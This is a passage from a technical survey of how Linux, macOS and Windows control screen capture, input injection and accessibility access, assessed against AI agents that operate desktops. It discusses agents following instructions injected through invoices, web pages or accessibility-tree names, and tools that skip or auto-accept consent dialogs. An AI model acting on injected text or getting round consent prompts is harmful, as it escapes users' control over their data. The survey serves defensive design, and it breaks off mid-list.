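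Jensen (2024), in *APIs for persistent remote access and headless/hybrid sessions*, argued that these needs require a separate interface. In remote assistance, the local user consents, chooses what to share and watches, whereas in persistent access the remote user wants the whole desktop and the local console should show none of it. Jensen thought both could use PipeWire for the picture and libei for the input, so the disagreement is mostly about who gives permission and when. GNOME already handles some of this outside the portal. Its Remote Desktop service, which the owner turns on in the settings, accepts connections from anyone with the right username and password.

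TeamViewer, a commercial remote-access service, says it cannot offer unattended access through portals because someone has to approve the first connection and remote access does not work before login. With stored permission, it can offer what it calls semi-unattended access on some compositors.

Other developers are at their machines to answer the prompts but object to how often they appear. On GNOME 48, xdotool's maintainer was asked to "Allow remote interaction" every few minutes and couldn't find a way to make the answer permanent. Nick Bolton runs the company behind Synergy, which shares one keyboard and mouse among several computers. In *Plans for Wayland permission dialogs*, Bolton (2025) describes seeing hundreds of dialogs on some days of development and often accepting them without checking the application's name. Bolton eventually wrote a tool that accepted the dialogs automatically,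 without a person consenting to each one, and warned others not to use it.

Desktops have been moving towards lasting permissions. In February 2025, a user asked KDE for one in *Allow an app to use Remote Desktop permission permanently*, and KDE marked the request as resolved in Plasma 6.3. That August, the open-source project on which Synergy builds began using restore tokens. An April 2026 pre-release added lasting permission to the Input Capture portal, which passes the user's physical input to a program, according to NewReleases' *flatpak/xdg-desktop-portal 1.21.1*.

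The first approval is still a problem on a machine with no screen. Dobrogost (2025), in *Make it possible to select screen(s) to share in xdg-desktop-portal*, asked KDE for a way to choose the screens in advance from the command line. KDE developer David Redondo called this tricky because the desktop would have to create stored data and a matching token beforehand, and the application would have to know the token. He also considered an override that would skip the dialog for one named application. Saved permission can also fail to persist. Bilro (2026), in *krfb does not save setting to allow remote control without asking*, reported that a computer without a monitor refused remote connections after every reboot until someone confirmed the dialog on it, even though Bilro had ticked the box to restore access.

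Agent developers have the same complaint, and some have worked around the portal. In *Building an MCP Server for Linux Desktop GUI Automation on Wayland*, Yoo rejects the portal for agents because a person must authorize each use. Yoo's tool, kwin-mcp, starts a separate KDE session for the agent and connects to KWin's own input server there, so no dialog appears. Cua mostly operates controls through the accessibility interface, which needs no portal grant. Cua's *Platform support* page lists GNOME as supported with limits, and KDE and Hyprland as experimental.

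Lasting grants are harder to justify for agents than for remote access, because a lasting grant to an agent also covers whatever it does in response to injected text. Asking before every session would help only a little, because the user answers before the agent has read anything. The portal's calls also have no field for the task, so a user who approves a session to fill in an expense form gives the agent the same access as for any other task.

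## macOS: permission attached to an identified app

On macOS, permission to read the screen or control other programs belongs to a particular app, which the system recognizes by its code signature. macOS can identify any properly signed app, sandboxed or not, whereas a Linux portal often can't reliably identify a program outside a sandbox. macOS also stores the user's decision, so the app doesn't need to present a token next time.

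Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC) stores and applies these answers. It also covers the camera, the microphone, contacts, photos and certain folders. Because TCC is meant to protect privacy, some of its limits are odd. For example, an app needs TCC's approval to read files in the user's Documents folder but not to save a new one there, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026), which describes macOS 26.4.

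### From request to decision

The Eclectic Light Company traces what happens when an app tries to read a protected folder. A background process called `tccd` handles these attempts, and it handles requests to capture the screen or control other apps in roughly the same steps.

1. The program makes a request, such as to list a folder or capture the display.
2. The system service in charge of that resource asks `tccd` whether to allow it.
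3. `tccd` works out which app is responsible for the program and checks that app's signature.
4. It looks in its database for an earlier decision about this app and this kind of access.
5. If there is one, the service follows it. If not, macOS asks the user or refuses.

In the third step, a signature is harder to fake than a name. A developer signs an app with a certificate from Apple, and the signature covers the app's code, its identifier and the developer's identity. With each decision, TCC stores a requirement that the app must meet, usually that the identifier and the developer match. An update from the same developer meets this requirement and keeps the permission, but a different program using the same name does not. If somebody builds a harness without a certificate, macOS recognizes it by a hash of its code, so each new build can count as a new program and need permission again.

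macOS asks for different permissions in different ways. The dialog for controlling another app has an Allow button, according to Apple's *Mac User Guide*. For Accessibility, which covers the whole desktop, the alert offers only "Open System Settings" and "Deny", according to Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac*. The user must then find the app in a list and turn on a switch, which makes an accidental grant less likely. Some of these settings also require an administrator.

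A program that could edit TCC's database could bypass all of this, so the database must be protected to meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. Apple tightened that protection in macOS 27. According to beta release notes quoted by Tsai (2026), a Mac developer who blogs about such changes, apps can no longer access the local database directly. The user's database has also moved to a new, protected location. A commenter on Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* points out that the protection still depends on System Integrity Protection, a macOS feature that guards system files and that a Mac's owner can turn off.

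### Agents that run inside another app

Many agents have no app of their own. The harness may be a script that a developer starts from a terminal, or a helper process inside a larger product. TCC's dialog must still name an app, so TCC follows what The Eclectic Light Company calls the attribution chain, from the process that made the request up to the app responsible for it. For most commands a user runs in Terminal, that app is Terminal.

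Suppose a developer starts a Python harness this way. When the harness first tries to capture the screen, macOS asks for permission for Terminal, and the switch in System Settings is also for Terminal. Once the developer allows it, other commands run in Terminal can capture the screen too, including an installer the developer runs next month and any command the agent runs. The Eclectic Light Company warns of the same problem with Full Disk Access, which many people give to Terminal so that their tools can read protected files. If one of those tools is malicious, it also has that access.

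Code editors work similarly. *Issue*, a post on Apple's developer forum about macOS 26.1, reports that when a program starts from VS Code, the screen recording list shows VS Code instead of the program. Commands from a coding agent running in the editor's built-in terminal can use the same permission.

A helper tool can rely on the permissions of the app that launches it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) describes an app that contains a small indexing tool. The tool has no interface, so it can get consent only through the app. If the user runs the same tool from Terminal, it depends on Terminal's permissions. An agent company can therefore put its harness in a helper and request permission in the name of its main app. A user who thinks of that app as a chat window may not expect the helper to control the desktop.

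Users can also have trouble finding a permission after granting it. The forum thread *Issue* reports that a plain executable (a program file without the usual app packaging) could request, receive and use screen recording permission without ever appearing in the list where the user would turn it off. In another thread, *Binary executable requires Accessibility Permissions in Tahoe*, an Apple engineer said this was a bug in macOS 26.1 that affected a wide range of privacy settings.

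This is ambient authority, as Miller and colleagues use the term. A command uses Terminal's permission without selecting it, and TCC cannot distinguish a command the developer typed from one the agent chose after reading a malicious web page.

### What the three permissions allow

An agent that works through the graphical interface usually needs one permission to read the screen and another to control apps. The Automation permission is a narrower way to control apps, and it works only with those that support it.

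| Permission | What the app can do | How far one grant reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Screen & System Audio Recording | Capture the display or individual windows, and the sound the Mac is playing | Everything on the screen, or sound only if the user prefers |
| Accessibility | Read other apps' accessibility trees, operate their controls, and send mouse and keyboard events | The whole desktop |
| Automation | Send commands to another app, which carries them out | One controlling app and one controlled app |

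**Screen & System Audio Recording** lets an app read pixels but not click or type. An app without this permission may still get a picture. *Issue* reports a screenshot of the desktop background with no windows on it, so a harness that does not check its permission could send the model a picture of an apparently empty desktop. An app without the permission may also be able to find out which apps are open. *CGWindowListCopyWindowInfo returns kCGWindowOwnerName for other apps without Screen Recording permission*, a developer's forum post about the fourth beta of macOS 27, reports that such an app could list other apps' windows and the names of the apps that owned them. The post calls this a regression from macOS 26.

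The **Accessibility** permission lets an app read the accessibility tree and inject input. Apple's *App privacy access settings*, a guide for administrators, describes it loosely as letting apps "run scripts and system commands to control their Mac". The configuration files that organizations use have a separate entry, `PostEvent`, for sending mouse and keyboard events, but the user sees one switch for both.

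In macOS 27, Apple renamed that switch "Device Control and Data Access" and made its warning blunter. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) reports that the warning in version 27.2 says an app with this access can send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any app. The warning is reasonable even though contacts, photos and screen recording each have their own permission, because a program that can click anywhere and read the accessibility tree can open the Contacts app and read what appears.

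**Automation** uses Apple Events, messages that one app sends to request an action from another, such as creating a reminder or returning the text of a document. The receiving app's developer decides which commands to support. TCC stores the user's decision for each pair of apps, so permission for a harness to control Reminders does not let it control Mail. The user can change these permissions under a separate Automation heading in System Settings, according to Apple's *Allow apps to control other apps on Mac*.

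Automation permission covers a pair of apps, the one sending commands and the one receiving them. This limits which apps an agent can reach, but not what it does there. A harness with permission to control Mail can both read and send messages. The controlled app carries out each command with its own access to files and accounts, which can make it a confused deputy. Automation can't click at screen coordinates, so an agent built around screenshots still needs Accessibility permission.

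### ScreenCaptureKit and the system's window picker

ScreenCaptureKit is Apple's current programming interface for capturing the screen. A program first gets a list of the available displays, apps and windows. It then builds a filter that might include a single window or a whole display minus certain apps. Finally, it uses that filter to start a video stream or take a screenshot.

A harness could use the filter to leave out the password manager. But a program with the general recording permission sets its own filter and can change it at any time, so the filter keeps private material out only if the developer chooses to use it that way.

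In macOS 14, Apple added a system window picker that lets a program capture what the user selects without needing the general permission. The user selects windows, apps or a display in macOS's own interface, and the program receives a filter for that selection. The Eclectic Light Company describes the same distinction for files as one between consent and intent. An app needs consent to search a folder, but when a user picks a file in the Open dialog, that choice shows intent, and macOS grants access to the file without another prompt. A separate system process runs the dialog, so the app doesn't see the list of files.

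The picker works well for sharing a window in a video meeting but is more awkward for an agent, because somebody has to be there to choose. If the user selected single windows, the selection also excludes any window the agent opens later. The picker controls only what the program sees. The harness still needs the Accessibility permission to click and type, which applies to the whole desktop.

Since macOS 15, Apple has pushed developers towards the picker by repeatedly asking users to confirm access for apps that capture the screen without it. *Sequoia Screen Recording Prompts and the Persistent Content Capture Entitlement* (Tsai, 2024) covers this change as it developed during the beta. Remote-access products can't easily rely on someone to respond, because there may be nobody at the Mac. Apple offers them the persistent content capture entitlement, a right recorded in the app's signature,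 which developers have to apply to Apple for.

In its documentation, Apple describes the entitlement as for VNC apps, a common type of remote-desktop software. In the forum thread *Capture Screen pre-login contex on macOS 15 Sequoia*, an Apple engineer said it was for screen sharing products. A computer-use agent also captures the screen for long periods with nobody watching, but it isn't remote-desktop software in the usual sense, and Apple's description doesn't mention agents.

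### What macOS 27 changed

Apple released macOS 27 (Golden Gate) on September 14, 2026. By November 9 the current version was 27.2.1, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Golden Gate*.

The "Remote Desktop" entry in the privacy settings is older than the fourth beta. N-able's *Enable Privacy & Security settings*, a guide for customers of that company's management software, lists it for macOS 15 and later, and it is in Apple's current list. The developer of a remote-support tool reported seeing it in the fourth beta, separate from screen recording, in *Public API to silently query "Remote Desktop" TCC authorization status*, a post on Apple's developer forum. Apple's description mentions only access "through the Remote Desktop app", but other companies ask for the permission as well. Splashtop's *How to allow remote access on macOS* recommends granting it to avoid the repeated reminders.

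The forum is the only source of further detail. The remote-support developer found that granting Remote Desktop permission did not grant screen recording, or vice versa, and that an app could not check for Remote Desktop permission without triggering an alert. An Apple engineer replied that there seemed to be no interface for checking it. A second post, *MDM*, equates the Remote Desktop entry with the persistent capture entitlement and complains that organizations cannot approve it in advance.

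Organizations use device management to configure their employees' Macs remotely. Until macOS 27, they could use a configuration profile to give an app Accessibility permission without asking the employee. Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates*, written before the release, says that Apple deprecated this in version 26.2 and removed it in 27. An Apple engineer quoted the same rule to a customer in the forum thread *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*. The betas handled the change inconsistently.

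The main evidence of what happened on actual Macs is another forum thread, *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*. One team found that the fifth beta installed its profile and showed it as complete but ignored the Accessibility grant, so an audit would have missed the failure. A second team erased a Mac and applied its old profile, which worked. The employee could now turn the permission off, but turning it back on didn't restore the app's access. A later poster reported that the profile worked and that the switch correctly turned the permission off and on. The same poster found the switch locked for a command-line program and suspected a bug.

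The forum posts contradict Apple's pages on whether an old profile can still grant Accessibility, but according to both, the employee can usually revoke it. When someone in the thread raised this, the Apple engineer answered, "We really want the user to be in control here." Microsoft (2026) gave its customers the same warning in August, because its software for preventing data leaks depends on Accessibility.

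The companies that objected make security and monitoring software. One argued in the thread that an employer cannot enforce monitoring if employees can decline it. Another objection was that a background service has no window and the user never launches it, so there is no obvious time to show a prompt. Both objections would apply to an agent that an employer installs on every desktop. But such an agent could read and operate everything the employee has open, which is a strong reason to tell the employee about it and let them turn it off.

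Apple's replacement for silent grants is a consolidated consent prompt for supervised devices, which are those an organization owns and manages. The first time an employee opens an app, macOS shows one request for all the permissions the organization has chosen, with the organization's name and reason. If the employee selects "Allow", the default button, macOS doesn't ask about those permissions again. If the employee selects "Not Now", macOS asks about each one separately when the app needs it.

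Apple says that the older prompts, which had no default, led to incorrect choices and unnecessary support calls. The new prompt is quicker, but its default button and the employer's name at the top also make users less likely to refuse. The prompt can cover Accessibility, the camera, the microphone and several other permissions. Screen recording is not on Apple's list, so an agent that uses screenshots would still need a separate grant.

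Administrators were still working out the new system when macOS 27 came out. In *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control and data* (dmccluskey, 2026), a thread on a forum for customers of the device-management company Jamf, one administrator asked how to deal with the renamed setting the day after the release. Someone replied that Jamf had a template for the new consent prompt. Another administrator still saw the Device Control and Data Access prompts on newly enrolled Macs running macOS 27, but not on 27.2.

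### Limits for chosen apps in the 27.3 beta

Apple is now testing a more substantial change. It announced the plan in October 2026 and included the change in the second beta of macOS 27.3 on November 16 (Viticci, 2026, *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*). macOS 27.3 was still in beta on December 4.

The new version splits Device Control and Data Access into two categories. "Accessibility" returns as a permission for assistive technology, whose developers can apply for an entitlement that keeps installation simple. Other software that needs to control apps comes under "System and App Protection Override", which lets the user choose which apps it may access, such as Mail but not Messages. MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control* (2026) connects the change with apps that use AI agents, and an agent company would presumably have to use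 the second category.

This is closer to a row in an access matrix, with a separate entry for each app. But permissions that users granted before the update remain in effect, so an agent that already had access to the whole desktop keeps it. Users also grant access by app rather than by window, so an agent that needs one web page must be given access to the whole browser.

Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, objects that a program cannot tell macOS which apps or folders it needs, or find out which ones the user chose. The developer has to explain the choice in a manual or welcome screen, and the user has to make it by hand. Apple advises unsure users to contact the developer. Another developer, quoted by Tsai, doubts that apps will handle every combination of allowed and refused items, or that users will understand the consequences. A later beta partly addresses Tsai's objection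 for files. Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, reports that a feature called Private Folders lets an app request particular sensitive folders. Tsai would also like a read-only option, because users might share data more readily with an app that cannot damage it.

In the expense task on macOS 27.2, a harness that takes screenshots and clicks would normally need two permissions, one for screen recording and one called Device Control and Data Access. With both, it can see the private chat and type into it, and if the employee started the harness from Terminal, other commands in Terminal can do the same. The window picker could limit what the agent sees to the invoice and the form, but if a chat message took the keyboard focus, the agent could still type the total into the chat. Automation would avoid that mistake if the invoice viewer and the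 expense program both accepted suitable commands, because the harness would address each app by name and have no permission for the chat. Under the 27.3 beta, the employee could limit the agent to the two programs it needs, but if the form and the chat are web pages in the same browser, choosing the browser would give the agent access to both.

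## Windows: integrity levels and the UI Access exemption

On Windows, an ordinary program can send clicks and keystrokes to the user's other ordinary programs without requesting permission. Windows has no equivalent of the macOS Accessibility switch. The main restriction is User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI), which limits what a program can do to the windows of programs with a higher trust level.

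### Why Microsoft added UIPI

Programs on Windows control windows largely by sending them messages. A message can signal that the user has pressed a key, retrieve the contents of a text field, or replace them. Before Windows Vista came out in 2007, any process could control any window on the same desktop this way, according to Google Project Zero, a security research team.

Some of those windows belonged to programs running as SYSTEM, an account with almost complete control of the computer. A user with a limited account could operate such a window and perhaps gain the program's powers. This became known as a shatter attack, and it made the privileged program a confused deputy. Developers usually fixed the problem by removing the windows from privileged programs.

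Vista made that fix impractical by introducing User Account Control (UAC), which runs an administrator's everyday programs with limited rights and asks before giving any program full rights. An installer with full rights now shared the desktop with a browser that had limited rights, and both needed to display windows. Microsoft added UIPI to stop programs with limited rights from controlling programs with full rights. Vista also stopped running users' programs on the desktop that services use.

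### Integrity levels and what they block

UIPI depends on integrity levels, which express how far Windows trusts a process. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* gives the four main levels and their values as low (4,096), medium (8,192), high (12,288) and system (16,384). Most programs run at medium. A program that the user runs as administrator gets high, and system services get system. Low is for programs designed to run with very few rights, such as Internet Explorer in Protected Mode.

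A process normally inherits the integrity level of the process that started it. A harness therefore runs at medium integrity if a developer launches it from an ordinary terminal, and at high integrity if the terminal is running as administrator.

When a process first uses the Windows graphics system, Windows gives it a privilege level for its user interface, based on its integrity level. That level covers all the process's windows and does not change afterwards. UIPI then stops a process from doing the following to a process at a higher level:

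- sending its windows most messages that would change something, such as one that replaces the text in a field
- attaching hooks, which intercept another program's events, or loading code into it
- injecting clicks or keystrokes into its windows

Windows programs usually inject input with `SendInput`. Microsoft's *User Account Control*, a reference page for administrators, states that a program without the UI Access exemption can interact only with programs at its own integrity level or below.

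Messages that only read data, such as a request for the text in a field, can generally still reach a program at a higher integrity level. A program can also choose to accept particular messages from programs at lower levels, according to Microsoft's *What is User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) on Vista*.

When UIPI blocks a message, the function that sent it still returns success. A harness that relied on this result would report to the model that its action had worked, and the model would have to detect the failure from an unchanged screen in the next screenshot.

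Windows has no setting to turn off integrity checks, and they continue even if an administrator disables UAC. This partly meets Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always be invoked. But with UAC disabled, all of an administrator's programs run at high integrity, so UIPI does little to separate them.

### Four cases

| Harness | Target | Example of the target | Can the harness inject input? |
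|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Medium | The expense form | Yes |
| Medium | High | A command prompt running as administrator | No |
| High | Medium | The private chat | Yes |
| Low | Medium | The expense form | No |

**Medium to medium** is the usual case for an agent. Microsoft states that UIPI does not interfere with messages between programs at the same level. The employee started the harness, the invoice viewer, the chat and the password manager normally, so they all run at medium. Any of them can send messages and input to any other, much as programs on a shared X11 display can.

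In the **medium to high** case, UIPI blocks the agent's input, as Microsoft intended. If the employee has opened a command prompt as administrator, the agent cannot type commands into it, whether the agent has misread the screen or is following instructions hidden in an invoice.

Running the harness at high integrity lets the agent control more windows than before. A developer might run the harness as administrator because its clicks had no effect on an installer. The harness could then operate the installer, every ordinary medium-integrity window, and any command prompt running as administrator. If the agent obeyed hidden instructions, it could carry them out in any of these windows.

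In the reverse case, **low to medium**, a harness running at low integrity could not type into the expense form or, by default, change the user's files. Lowering the harness to this level would protect the chat but leave the agent unable to do the task.

Integrity levels therefore can't express the access matrix row that the expense task needs, which lets the harness type into the form but not the chat. The form and the chat both run at medium integrity, so a harness that can type into one can type into the other.

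### What limits screen capture

UIPI does almost nothing to control which processes can read pixels. Microsoft lists the desktop window, which owns the screen surface, among the resources that processes at different integrity levels still share. A harness at medium integrity can therefore read the pixels of a command prompt that it cannot type into. Processes at different levels also share the clipboard, so the harness can read text copied from a program running as administrator.

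UIPI also does not control drawing on the screen, so a program with fewer rights can draw over the window of a program with more. This is a particular problem for an agent that finds its target by looking at pixels.

Windows has several screen capture interfaces. GDI, the original Windows drawing interface, lets a program copy what is on the display. Desktop Duplication, which Microsoft added in Windows 8, supplies a whole monitor's image as it changes. Neither prompts the user to choose what to share.

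Some programs also capture a window by loading code into the program that owns it. Discord's *Windows Capturing Application Window for Screen Share and Go Live* describes this as the chat service's default method before it moved to a newer interface on Windows 11. UIPI does block this method when the window's owner runs at a higher integrity level than the capturing program.

Windows.Graphics.Capture, the newer interface, has been available since 2018. Microsoft's developer guide *Screen capture* describes a picker in which the user selects one window or display. The program receives an object representing that selection and uses it to start capturing. Windows draws a yellow border around whatever the program is capturing.

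Windows runs the picker itself for the same reason macOS does. Microsoft's *New ways to do screen capture* (2019) explains that apps built on the Universal Windows Platform (UWP), a newer and more restricted app model, cannot fake a request to see other programs' windows. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *Screen capture* says an app must open the picker once for each item it captures, so the employee would have to use it twice to share the invoice and the form. The app can then reuse each selection for several capture sessions.

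Ordinary desktop programs can skip the picker by specifying a monitor or window in code, which Microsoft's *IGraphicsCaptureItemInterop interface* has allowed since version 1903 of Windows 10. To select a window, the program supplies the window's handle, an identifier that Windows assigns, according to Microsoft's *IGraphicsCaptureItemInterop::CreateForWindow*. The program gets back the same kind of object that the picker returns. An agent's harness is usually a desktop program, so its developer decides whether the employee sees a picker.

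Packaged apps, which declare in advance what they need, face more conditions. Microsoft's *uap11:Capability* lists separate capabilities for capturing without the picker and without the border. The app must also get the user's consent through a prompt before Windows removes the border, according to a copy of Microsoft's reference page *GraphicsCaptureSession.IsBorderRequired Property*.

The "Screenshots and screen recording" settings page in Windows 11 lets users control Microsoft Store apps one at a time, but all desktop programs share a single switch, according to Geek Rewind's *How to enable or disable let apps take screenshots and record screen*. When that switch is off, a program that tries to capture the screen may get a blank image or an error. An employee who turned it off to stop an agent might therefore also stop screen sharing in a meeting program.

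The page also shows which apps have captured the screen in the last seven days, as demonstrated in a Windows help forum post, *See Screenshot and Screen Recording Recent Activity by Apps in Windows 11*. This could help the employee find out that an agent had captured the screen, but only afterwards.

Salman (2026), in *Inconsistent "Screenshots and screen recording" privacy permissions for Signed MSIX*, reported that a packaged app's screen capture permission was off by default for some users and sometimes switched off after updates. An AI-generated reply pointed to a policy that lets an organization allow or block capture for particular packaged apps, whatever the user chooses.

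Microsoft's *Windows desktop apps and privacy* states that Windows privacy settings "don't control how desktop apps access personal data". Microsoft's *App permissions* explains that desktop apps have permission to use all system resources, so the settings cannot limit their capabilities. The screenshot setting is an exception, but it would be risky to rely on it to contain a program that was trying to get around it.

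The program that owns a window can protect it more selectively. Barré's *How to Exclude Your Windows App from Screen Capture and Recall* shows how a developer can mark a window so that it does not appear in captures. Barré focuses mainly on Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots, but the mark also works against other screen capture. A password manager could use it to keep its window out of an agent's screenshots. But the mark does not block input, and it hides the window from every program that captures the screen, including one the user wants to share it with.

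### UI Access

UIPI created a problem for people who use assistive software. A screen reader normally runs at medium integrity level, and Google Project Zero explains that UIPI prevented it from reading an administrator program's windows or clicking their buttons. A blind user could have started an installer and then been unable to use it.

Microsoft's solution was UI Access, a flag that exempts a process from most of UIPI's restrictions. Windows gives a program this flag only if it meets three conditions:

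- Its manifest, a description embedded in the program file, requests UI Access.
- It has a digital signature that leads back to a certificate authority the computer trusts.
- It is in a folder that only administrators can change, such as Program Files.

A program cannot get UI Access just by requesting it in its manifest. Raymond Chen, a longtime Windows developer, explains in Microsoft's *Why is it so hard to write a program* (2012) that every piece of malware would then make the same request, and UIPI would lose its value. The signature makes the developer easier to identify, and revoking the certificate takes UI Access away. The folder rule makes it harder for an attacker to tamper with the files that the program loads. Administrators can relax the folder rule, but Windows still checks the signature.

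A program with UI Access can bring any window to the front and use `SendInput` on it. It can also read keyboard and mouse input at all integrity levels, so it could record what the user types into an administrator's command prompt. According to Google Project Zero, UI Access alone doesn't let a program load code into a process at a higher integrity level.

Windows also raises the program's integrity level so that ordinary programs can't take it over and use its exemption. On a standard account, the level goes up by 16, to just above medium. When an administrator runs the program normally, UAC raises the level to high.

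Windows shows no consent prompt when a program with UI Access starts. Someone who depends on a screen reader may need it running to answer the prompt, so requiring consent first could lock that person out. An agent with the same exemption would gain access to windows at higher integrity levels without the user's approval.

The three conditions don't require a program to be assistive software. A company could meet them for its agent by signing it, having an administrator install it in Program Files and requesting UI Access in the manifest. Apple, by contrast, is asking developers of assistive technology to apply for an entitlement in macOS 27.3.

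Microsoft says that screen readers need UI Access but most applications don't. It also warns that a program with UI Access can exchange information with login prompts and with prompts for granting a program full rights. An agent with UI Access might therefore be able to answer a prompt meant for the user. An agent without it can still use ordinary programs, which is enough for the expense task.

### What Administrator Protection changed

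Administrator Protection is a newer feature that gives an administrator full rights only when a task needs them. It was off by default when Microsoft introduced it. Under UAC, programs with full rights and programs with limited rights use the same account and profile, which holds the user's settings and files. Administrator Protection runs programs with full rights under a separate, hidden administrator account with its own profile. Microsoft intends this separation to be a security boundary, which UAC is not.

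In 2026, Google Project Zero reported that five of nine bypasses of Administrator Protection, all since fixed, came from the way Windows implemented UI Access. In the original design, a program with UI Access ran at high integrity but still used the limited user's account and profile. The user's ordinary programs could change settings in that profile, so Administrator Protection's boundary did not fully protect a program that could access administrators' windows.

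When Administrator Protection is on, Windows now runs programs with UI Access under a restricted version of the hidden administrator account, so they no longer share a profile with the user's ordinary programs.

An agent with UI Access would presumably start without the user's own settings and saved logins, but it could still reach the user's work by operating a browser window where the user was already logged in. Google Project Zero thinks it is too early to know whether Administrator Protection will work as a boundary, and argues that more rigorous testing would have caught many of the older problems before release.

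### Consent for desktop programs

Microsoft is now moving desktop programs towards permissions like those on a phone. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (February 2026) announced that Windows will prompt users when an app tries to install unintended software or use sensitive resources such as files, the camera or the microphone. Users will be able to review and change their answers later. Microsoft also expects AI agents to make their behavior more visible to users and administrators.

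The announcement does not mention screen capture or input injection. Its list of sensitive resources ends with "and others", so Microsoft could add them but has not promised to. Microsoft quotes Ari Weinstein of OpenAI in support of the plan. He says that as agents become more capable, it becomes more important for people to see and control what happens on their computers.

The part of the plan that reached testers first covers access to the camera, microphone and location. Until now, desktop programs have shared one switch for each, so letting Chrome use a webcam meant letting other desktop programs use it too. Windows Central's *Windows 11 will soon let you block camera and mic access* (2026) reports that a test build from August 17 contained hidden switches for each program. Pureinfotech's *Build 26340.9233 for Windows 11 26H2 updates AutoPlay dialog and privacy* lists them as a feature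 of a later August build.

The separate switches reached the Beta channel on October 30, according to *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade* (Huculak, 2026). A program must now request permission the first time it uses one of these resources. Programs that already had access keep it, much as existing agents do in the macOS 27.3 beta.

Windows has to identify each program to offer a separate switch for it. Huculak warns that some programs may appear under unexpected names because they use shared system components or run inside a browser. Others may appear as "Unsigned" because Windows cannot verify who published them. macOS has a similar problem when it shows Terminal instead of a harness. If Microsoft extended these permissions to capture or input, users might struggle to recognize an agent that ran as a script.

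These changes make little difference to the expense task for now. The harness, the invoice viewer, the expense form, the chat and the password manager all run at medium integrity. The harness can capture the whole display without showing a picker, so its screenshots include the chat, and also the password manager unless that program has excluded its window. If a chat message takes the keyboard focus, the agent can type the total into the reply box, and UIPI does not block it. The agent can also click "Allow" in another medium-integrity program's approval dialog. But Windows normally shows requests to give a program full rights on the secure desktop, a separate screen that the harness cannot reach. If the expense program is running as administrator, the harness can see the form but can't fill it in.

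## Accessibility interfaces as a route for agents

A harness can fill in the expense form through the operating system's accessibility interface, without taking a screenshot or moving the pointer. This interface lets assistive software read the accessibility tree and operate the controls in it. It is called AT-SPI (the Assistive Technology Service Provider Interface) on Linux, the Accessibility API (AX) on macOS, and UI Automation on Windows.

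### What the tree adds to pixels

An entry in the accessibility tree typically gives a control's role (such as button or text field), name, value, position and states (such as enabled or selected), and lists the actions the control supports. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a screenshot that contains the word "Send". An agent usually can't tell from the image whether the word belongs to a button, whether the button is enabled, or how to check that pressing it worked. The tree often contains this information.

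If the button supports a press action, the harness can ask the application to perform it instead of clicking, so the pointer doesn't move. The harness can also set the value of a specific field. In the expense task, this would keep the total out of the chat even if a message took the keyboard focus.

Many accessibility trees are incomplete, however. Liu and colleagues report that an agent may still have to find some things visually, such as video timelines, remote desktops and custom-drawn areas. Trees can also be out of date or misleading. In a browser, web pages control much of the tree's content, and Chromium's *Security Guidelines for the Accessibility Tree* warn developers not to trust the tree. An attacker can inject a prompt through a button's name as well as through visible text.

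### Who may read and act

| Interface | Who may read the tree and use its actions | What the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| AT-SPI (Linux) | Any program running under the user's account, unless a sandbox blocks it | Nothing |
| AX (macOS) | An app with the Accessibility permission | Whether to allow the app |
| UI Automation (Windows) | Any program, for windows at its own integrity level or below | Nothing |

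None of the three interfaces has separate permissions for reading and acting. The Linux entry comes from GNOME's *DBus API allows manipulation by any outside app that requests access*, an open request to tighten AT-SPI. Microsoft notes that on Windows, UIPI does not interfere with UI Automation between programs at medium integrity, and its *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies* reserves the UI Access exemption for assistive software.

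Chromium's developers do not consider it a vulnerability that other programs can control the browser through accessibility interfaces. They explain that accessibility software needs the same level of control as the person using Chrome. This is reasonable for a screen reader, which carries out that person's commands, but an AI agent may instead follow instructions in something it reads, such as an invoice.

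### What checks on pixels and clicks miss

Suppose the employee uses GNOME's portal to share only the invoice and the form, which keeps the chat out of the agent's video stream. If the chat application exposes its messages through AT-SPI, an unsandboxed harness can still read them as text and press the reply button. These requests don't go through the portal, so the employee sees no dialog. They aren't emulated input events either, so the compositor can't stop them by pausing the agent's virtual keyboard and pointer.

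The other systems have similar gaps. On macOS, an employee who denies an agent screen recording but grants it Accessibility hides the image of the chat but leaves its text readable. On Windows, a program can hide its window's pixels from screen capture, but this does not cover UI Automation, which is a separate channel. All these desktops therefore fail Anderson's first requirement.

*A11y Attacks* (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2014) was the first security evaluation of accessibility support across four major systems: Windows 8.1, Ubuntu 13.10, iOS 6 and Android 4.4. It described twelve attacks, one of them already public, that got past sandboxes, consent prompts or other protections. Consent prompts treated a click or keystroke as proof of the user's decision, but accessibility features let programs produce both.

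Compatibility was one cause. Standard buttons and text fields handled accessibility requests the same way as physical input, so applications worked with assistive software without extra effort from their developers, but they could not easily tell accessibility requests from physical input. Security checks were divided among the assistive program, the operating system and the application, and none of them had enough information to enforce a sensible policy.

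Of the four systems, only Android made the user turn on accessibility access for each app, and an app given that access received all of it. Jang and colleagues recommended at least separating permission to read other apps from permission to control them.

### AT-SPI on Wayland

Wayland stops programs from using one another's windows, but this restriction doesn't cover AT-SPI, which runs separately over D-Bus. In *xdg-app and a11y*, written when Flatpak was still called xdg-app, Catanzaro (2015) called the AT-SPI connection "a total sandbox escape" because a program could use it to inspect other applications and send them keyboard input. Blocking the connection would have made sandboxed applications inaccessible to people who rely on assistive technology. According to a comment in sandbox rules on Launchpad, which hosts Ubuntu bug reports, AT-SPI was not designed to isolate applications.

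A redesign called Newton would put the compositor in the middle. GNOME (2024) describes a working prototype:

1. An assistive program connects to the compositor and asks for the tree of a surface, which is roughly a window.
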